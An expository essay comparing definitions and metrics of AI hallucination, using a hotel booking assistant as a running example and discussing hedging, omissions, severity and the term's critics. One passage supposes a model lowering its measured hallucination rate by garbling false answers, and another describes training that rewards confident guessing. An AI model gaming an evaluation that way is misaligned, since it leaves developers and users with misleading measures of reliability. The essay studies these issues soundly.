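The wrong deadline, the rude reply and the pool reply are all hallucinations under Chakraborty and colleagues' definition, because each has a plausible form but a fault in its content. The correct reply and the garbled one are not hallucinations, because the correct reply has no fault and the garbled one has a fault only in its form.

The definition is less clear about a sixth reply, "Refund you cancel get until 24 hour before arrive", which is both false and ungrammatical. Let C, D, R and P stand for passing compliance, desirability, relevancy and plausibility. On a strict reading, a hallucination must have a plausible form:

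hallucination = (¬C ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬R) ∧ P,

where ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". On a loose reading, plausibility is a common feature of hallucinations but not a requirement:

hallucination = ¬C ∨ ¬D ∨ ¬R.

The sixth reply is a hallucination on the loose reading but not on the strict one. Four pass-or-fail results can combine in 16 ways. Of these, 7 are hallucinations on the strict reading and 14 on the loose reading.

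The formal wording favours the strict reading, since it describes an output that has a fault "but could be deemed syntactically plausible". Other passages favour the loose one. Chakraborty and colleagues write that hallucinated outputs may have "one or more of the core characteristics", which include being plausible, noncompliant, undesired or irrelevant. They also let developers skip measuring plausibility, in which case it cannot be a requirement. But the "one or more" sentence cannot be a full definition, because the correct reply is plausible and would count as a hallucination too.

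The strict reading fits the usual reason for worrying about hallucinations, which is that they deceive people. But under this reading, a model could lower its hallucination rate by garbling its false answers. The loose reading avoids this, but it makes plausibility irrelevant to the verdict. A developer can avoid both problems by counting every content failure and reporting how many had a plausible form. The two readings would give similar rates for current chatbots, which rarely write garbled text. The gap could be wider for robot plans, where plausibility means looking like a reasonable attempt at the goal.

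The definition's wording also leaves developers to decide whether a partly irrelevant reply counts as a hallucination. Suppose the assistant gives the right deadline and then adds the pool's opening hours. Any content outside the chosen topics fails the relevancy criterion, but the definition mentions only outputs that are "completely irrelevant", and half of this reply is relevant. The pasta recipe with a song added is a similar case, and Chakraborty and colleagues call the song irrelevant.

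### One measure under several criteria

The hotel replies show that the criteria ask different questions. The measurements are harder to keep apart. Chakraborty and colleagues list the metrics that researchers have used for each criterion, and note that the same metric can serve more than one:

| Metric | What it measures | Where it appears in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | How predictable the text is to a language model | Relevancy for question answering, plausibility for image captioning |
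| CHAIR | Objects in a caption that are not in the image | Compliance and relevancy for image captioning |
| POPE | Answers to yes-or-no questions about which objects are in an image | Compliance and relevancy for image captioning |
| Action probabilities | How likely the model considers each action | Compliance and relevancy for planning |

Similar metrics also appear under different criteria. BLEU and ROUGE both measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text. For question answering, BLEU is in the compliance column and ROUGE in the plausibility column. For planning, a metric called "non-compliance rate" is in the plausibility column.

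A developer who uses one measurement for two criteria can count a single fault twice. In the earlier example, the model invented a drink in its caption for a photograph of food. This raises the CHAIR score, so a developer who used CHAIR for both compliance and relevancy would record two failures. The caption also praised the table's appetising arrangement, which is the clearer case of irrelevance, but CHAIR would not detect it because the praise names no extra object.

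Using one metric for two criteria can also make different faults look the same. Suppose perplexity, measured with the guest's question as context, is 6 for the correct reply, 20 for the pool reply and 45 for the garbled one. A developer who used a cut-off of 15 for both relevancy and plausibility would fail the pool reply and the garbled reply on both criteria. The developer couldn't tell from these results that the pool reply is off topic and the garbled one is ungrammatical.

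A metric may also measure a different criterion from the one a developer chose it for. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, tested metrics on 120 short promotional lines that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. They compared each metric's scores with the share of annotators who saw an error in each line. One measure of similarity between text vectors correlated at only 0.12 with the annotators' judgements, because a line about the right hotel stayed similar to the description even when it contained an unsupported detail. Counting shared words reached 0.63. Chakraborty and colleagues list cosine similarity under compliance for question answering, but in this test vector similarity behaved more like a measure of topic.

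Because of this overlap, four scores are not necessarily four independent pieces of evidence. The criteria are still distinct, since a reply can fail one and pass the rest. A developer can check a set of metrics on replies like the five above. If the metrics work as intended, each faulty reply should fail only the criterion it was written to fail.

### Choosing the criteria for a deployment

Chakraborty and colleagues recommend a nine-step procedure. The first five steps settle what counts as a hallucination and how to measure it, and the other four produce a method for catching or preventing it. For the hotel, it might go like this:

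| Step | Hotel assistant |
|---|---|
| 1. Describe the model and what the developer can access | A commercial model that returns only text |
| 2. Choose a test setting close to real use | Past guest questions, with names removed |
| 3. Identify failure modes | Wrong deadlines, rudeness, answers about other services |
| 4. Sort the failure modes by criterion | Compliance, desirability and relevancy, respectively |
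| 5. Pick metrics for each criterion | Agreement with the policy, a tone score, a topic classifier |
| 6. Choose a method that suits the access available | One that needs only the text |
| 7. Decide whether to detect failures, prevent them or both | Both |
| 8. Choose a type of method | Look up the policy before and after writing |
| 9. Build it and test it in the deployment | Compare failure rates with and without the lookup |

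Step 3 requires most of the judgement, and Chakraborty and colleagues suggest three sources of failure modes for it. Some come from hard constraints, such as not contradicting the policy. Others come from the people the system affects, who can explain what behaviour they want. The developer finds the rest by testing the model with varied inputs and reading its published list of known faults. For example, the developer might discover that the assistant starts advertising the pool whenever a guest mentions children. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this search will not find every failure.

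The developer can drop any criterion that has no failure modes, except plausibility. Plausibility has no failure modes of its own in this procedure, so the developer includes it if the people involved care about being deceived by realistic outputs. For safety-critical systems, Chakraborty and colleagues recommend both detection and prevention, so that people learn about possible errors that the system fails to prevent.

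One fault can fit two criteria partly because the developer starts with the failures and then sorts them. It matters more that some test catches the pool reply than whether the reply belongs under relevancy or desirability.

### Why separate scores tell more than a sum

The simplest way to combine the criteria is to give one point for each pass. The correct reply scores 4 and each of the other four scores 3. But a guest who believes the wrong deadline could lose the price of a room, while a guest who receives the garbled reply can probably still work out the right deadline.

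Weights could make compliance count for more, but no fixed weight works for plausibility. With one point for each pass, the fluent wrong deadline scores 3 and the garbled wrong deadline scores 2, so the more deceptive reply gets the higher score. Subtracting a point for plausibility would reverse that order, but the correct reply would then score 2 and its garbled version 3. The effect of plausibility therefore has to depend on the results for the other criteria.

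A rule can combine the results without adding them up. For example, the program could block any reply that fails compliance, ask the model to try again if the reply fails relevancy, and ask it to reword the text if the reply fails desirability or plausibility. Each reply still gets one decision, and the log shows which criterion it failed.

The developer also has to record the results reply by reply, because the failure rates for the four criteria do not determine what share of replies fails at least one. If 5% of replies fail each criterion, that share could be anywhere from 5%, if the same replies fail all four, to 20%, if no reply fails more than one.

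A total can also hide a change in a model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues gave two small models factual questions and examined the ones they got wrong. They reworded each question, varied the instructions and the sampling settings, and sorted the questions into three groups. A question is a semantic illusion if any version produces the right answer, which suggests that the model has the knowledge but does not always use it. It is a confabulation if every version produces a confident wrong answer. In the remaining group, no version produces the right answer but at least one makes the model express uncertainty. These were the shares before and after the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know":

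| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| "I don't know" also allowed | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Most of the confabulations became expressions of uncertainty. A score that treated all failures to give the right answer alike would not show this change, which matters a good deal to users.

The groups also need different remedies. When models were instructed to give only the answer, seven uncertainty-based methods corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 3.9% of the confabulations. If the hotel assistant gives the right deadline when the guest rewords the question, the developer might fix the problem by changing the prompt. If no rewording works, the assistant probably needs a copy of the policy. An error's group depends on which rewordings were tested, since one more might show that an apparent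 confabulation is a semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings were enough for fairly stable labels.

### Which failures are hallucinations?

Researchers disagree about how many of these failures should be called hallucinations. This table applies four published approaches to the hotel replies and to one additional, hedged reply: "I think it's 24 hours before arrival, but I'm not sure."

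| Reply | Chakraborty and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues (*HAD*) | Alansari and Luqman (HalluScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong deadline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong deadline, hedged | Yes | Outside the definition | Yes | No |
| Rude | Yes | No | Yes, if the prompt asks for politeness | No |
| Pool | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as a misreading of the question |

Liu and colleagues take the narrowest view. They use "hallucination" only for claims that are false in the chosen reference world, because other failures have different causes and need different remedies. For example, giving the assistant a copy of the policy could correct the wrong deadline but would not make the assistant polite.

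In their payment-form example, an agent that tries to click a missing "Submit" button is hallucinating, because it has a false picture of the page. An agent that sees the two real buttons and presses "Cancel" by mistake has made a planning error. An agent that understands the page but ignores the request has failed to follow instructions. They also describe the reverse case, in which the page has a "Submit" button but the agent's picture leaves it out. A cautious agent might then say it doesn't know how to continue. It has not hallucinated, but the payment still fails, so a low hallucination rate does not show that an agent can do its job.

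Liu and colleagues also distinguish hallucinations from incentive errors, in which a model may be unsure but training has taught it to sound confident. Yet under their formal rule, any output with a false claim is a hallucination, whatever the cause. If the hotel assistant guesses "24 hours" because its training rewarded guessing, the reply is an incentive error in their discussion but a hallucination under the rule. The rule is more practical because a checker can compare the claim with the policy but usually cannot tell why the model made it.

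The best argument for a broader definition is that developers need to catch bad decisions even when those decisions imply no false claim. Clicking a missing button implies that the button exists, but a robot's thirty-move plan for a ten-move job implies nothing false. Chakraborty and colleagues offer one framework for both kinds of bad decision. Liu and colleagues can reply that developers could test for wasteful plans without calling them hallucinations.

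Xu and colleagues define hallucination broadly for a different practical reason, which is that one program can look for many kinds of fault. Their taxonomy has 11 types, including missing information and repetitive or disjointed text. They trained a model to name the type, mark the faulty words and correct them. On their own test set, the model told faulty outputs from good ones 89.1% of the time. But it did poorly on two types of factual error, with F1 scores of 35.9% for wrongly recalled facts and 26.9% for wrongly inferred ones. It often labelled these "no hallucination", mainly because it lacked the background knowledge to recognise them. The 89.1% figure therefore doesn't show how weak the model is at detecting false statements, the one kind of failure that all four approaches call a hallucination.

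The narrow meaning is safer for a published rate, because someone who reads that a hotel assistant hallucinates in 5% of its replies will assume those replies contain false statements, not that they are rude. The broader list is more useful inside a development team, as a reminder of what to test.

### Errors that come with a warning

HalluScore's exemption for hedged errors is sound in principle, because a hedge gives the user a reason to check the answer. Kim and colleagues defend the same distinction. They found that 23 of 24 first authors of hallucination papers agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Of the papers they audited, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

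A warning counts for less if the model goes ahead anyway. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tests 17 models with programming requests that nobody could fulfil, including some that rely on things that do not exist. It counts a response as a hallucination even if the model points out a problem before writing the code, though it ranks confident fabrication as more severe. These hedged responses made up 29% of hallucinations by the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, but 4% of those by the two oldest models. Exempting them would cut the rates of those three models by more than a quarter and hardly change the rates of the two oldest.

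The two rules suit different uses. A guest can act on a warning, but a warning has no effect on a program that runs the code automatically. Similarly, if an assistant sends its answer straight to the hotel's booking system, a wrong deadline does the same harm whether or not the answer was hedged.

Under Alansari and Luqman's HalluScore rules, the verdict can depend on how an answer is hedged. An answer that contains a phrase such as "many people believe" is a hallucination, so "many people believe it's 24 hours" would fail while "I think it's 24 hours" would pass, although both tell the guest that the deadline may be wrong. Alansari and Luqman also label a correct main answer with a false extra detail "no hallucination" and record the false words separately, whereas Liu and colleagues would label the whole output a hallucination.

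### Omissions and misleading truths

Suppose the hotel's policy also lets it keep a £20 booking fee. The reply "You can cancel for a refund until 48 hours before arrival" is still true, polite, on topic and well written, but the guest will get less money than expected. The reply passes all four criteria unless the developer has added a rule that replies must mention fees.

van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, offers a way to describe such cases for systems that turn data into text. It asks whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output. Here is how that works for the hotel, where the input is the deadline and the fee:

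| Relation | Example output | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows from the other | Refunds until 48 hours before arrival, minus £20 | Well matched |
| Only the output follows from the input | Refunds until 48 hours before arrival | Too weak |
| Only the input follows from the output | Refunds until 48 hours before arrival, minus £20, paid within three days | Too strong |
| Neither follows, but both could be true | Refunds arrive within three days | Independent |
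| They cannot both be true | Refunds until 24 hours before arrival, minus £20 | Contradictory |

The analysis separates cases that older schemes merge. Under the definitions from Ji and colleagues, the "too strong" and "independent" outputs would both be extrinsic hallucinations, because the source neither supports nor contradicts the added claim about three days. But the "too strong" output gives the guest the whole policy, while the "independent" output gives none of it. Ji and colleagues do not discuss omission, so their scheme has no category for the "too weak" output.

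The relevancy criterion can detect a change of subject, which logic alone cannot. Van Deemter points out that if the input describes a restaurant, "The cat is on the mat" falls into the same category as an unsupported claim that the restaurant is vegetarian. Likewise, the pool reply and the claim that refunds arrive within three days would both be "independent".

The full analysis also applies only when the task is to express everything in the input. A guest who asks about the deadline does not want the whole booking policy, so a good answer will usually count as "too weak". Someone still has to decide which omissions matter. Omitting the fee matters because it changes the guest's refund.

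Omissions can also mislead. In van Deemter's example, a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, so listeners assume that there won't be one, although the forecast contains no false statement. Reiter, in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, goes further and counts any statement that leads readers to a false belief as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. In one example, a basketball report gives Marc Gasol's 18 points for the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 pts", although Thomas scored his 15 for the other team.

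This rule protects readers better than a literal check of each claim, but it is harder to apply because readers draw different conclusions. In one of Reiter's own examples, some readers counted a statement about a team's "frontcourt" as a hallucination and others did not, because they disagreed about whether the term covers two players or three. Under the definition from Liu and colleagues, the basketball report passes unless the checker extracts the implied claim that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, so the verdict can depend as much on how carefully the checker extracts claims as on the definition.

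### Counting errors and weighing them

Reiter objects mainly to yes-or-no labels, because some hallucinations do far more damage than others. If a summary of a medical consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the error could change the patient's treatment, but the same error about the patient's wife probably won't. A system with more errors can be the better choice if fewer of them are harmful.

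Suppose one hotel assistant gets the pool's hours wrong in eight of every 1,000 replies, and each error costs guests about £1. Another gets the refund deadline wrong in two of every 1,000, and each error costs them £150. The first makes four times as many errors, but they cost guests about £8 per 1,000 replies, compared with about £300 for the second.

Errors in real hotel texts also vary in severity. Schmidtová and colleagues examined 60 passages that crowdworkers had marked as errors in hotel promotions, and found that 32 contained no real error. Of the other 28, they judged that 13 would be unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause complaints, and two could lead to demands for compensation or serious harm to the company's reputation. A raw count of 60 would have overstated the number of errors and hidden the differences in their importance. The severity levels are the researchers' estimates,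 not records of what customers did.

The severity scale should also account for harm, not just the number of errors. *End-to-End Aspect-Guided Review Summarization at Scale* (2025) describes a manual check of summaries of customer reviews for 341 products, which found no errors in 84% of the summaries. A misrepresentation was minor if the summary got exactly one aspect of the product wrong and major if it got more than one wrong, with the same rule for omissions. This scale is easy to apply, but it does not measure harm. Leaving out reviewers' reports that a heater catches fire would be minor, while leaving out comments on its colour and packaging would be major.

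None of the four criteria measures severity directly. Wrong deadlines of 24 hours and 47 hours both fail compliance, but the 24-hour one would cause far more guests to miss the real deadline. A developer can treat severity as part of desirability or record it separately for every failure.

### Objections to the word itself

Some writers want to drop the word "hallucination". Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, collected 333 papers that defined the term and found no consistent meaning. They also report two objections from psychiatry, that language models cannot have false perceptions because they have no senses, and that using the name of a symptom for a software fault may add to the stigma of mental illness. "Confabulation" and "delusion" have the same medical associations, so Maleki and colleagues prefer terms such as "fact fabrication". That term would fit the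 wrong deadline but not the rude reply or the pool reply.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that "bullshit" describes a language model's outputs better than "hallucination" or "lie", because a model cannot care about truth. They use the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, for speech produced without concern for whether it is true. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* presents their practical concern that treating programs as agents can shift blame away from programmers and users.

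Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can bullshit, meaning that they can answer factual questions without first assessing whether the answers are true. But she argues that they need not do so if they have suitable guardrails. A hotel assistant that checked each reply against the policy before sending it might not be bullshitting, even if it occasionally made a mistake.

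Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit", arguing that all three metaphors fail to explain chatbots' factual mistakes, and ask what anyone would lose by giving them up. A metaphor should help people understand something less familiar through something more familiar. It can fail if the two things are too different, if it is unclear how their parts correspond, or if the familiar thing is itself unclear. Pantsar and Fabry sort mistakes into linguistic, factual, and harmful or otherwise undesired ones, which roughly match failures of plausibility, compliance and desirability, but they have no separate category for relevancy.

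Ji and colleagues defend the metaphor because a hallucination is an unreal perception that feels real. Similarly, a hallucinated text seems natural and grounded in a source, and readers find it hard to spot at first glance. This defence works for the fluent wrong deadline but not for its garbled version, so it supports the strict reading of the four-criteria definition. Liu and colleagues make the more practical argument that the word is now too well established to replace. Whichever general term its developer prefers, the hotel can still learn what to fix from a plain description such as "gave the wrong refund deadline".
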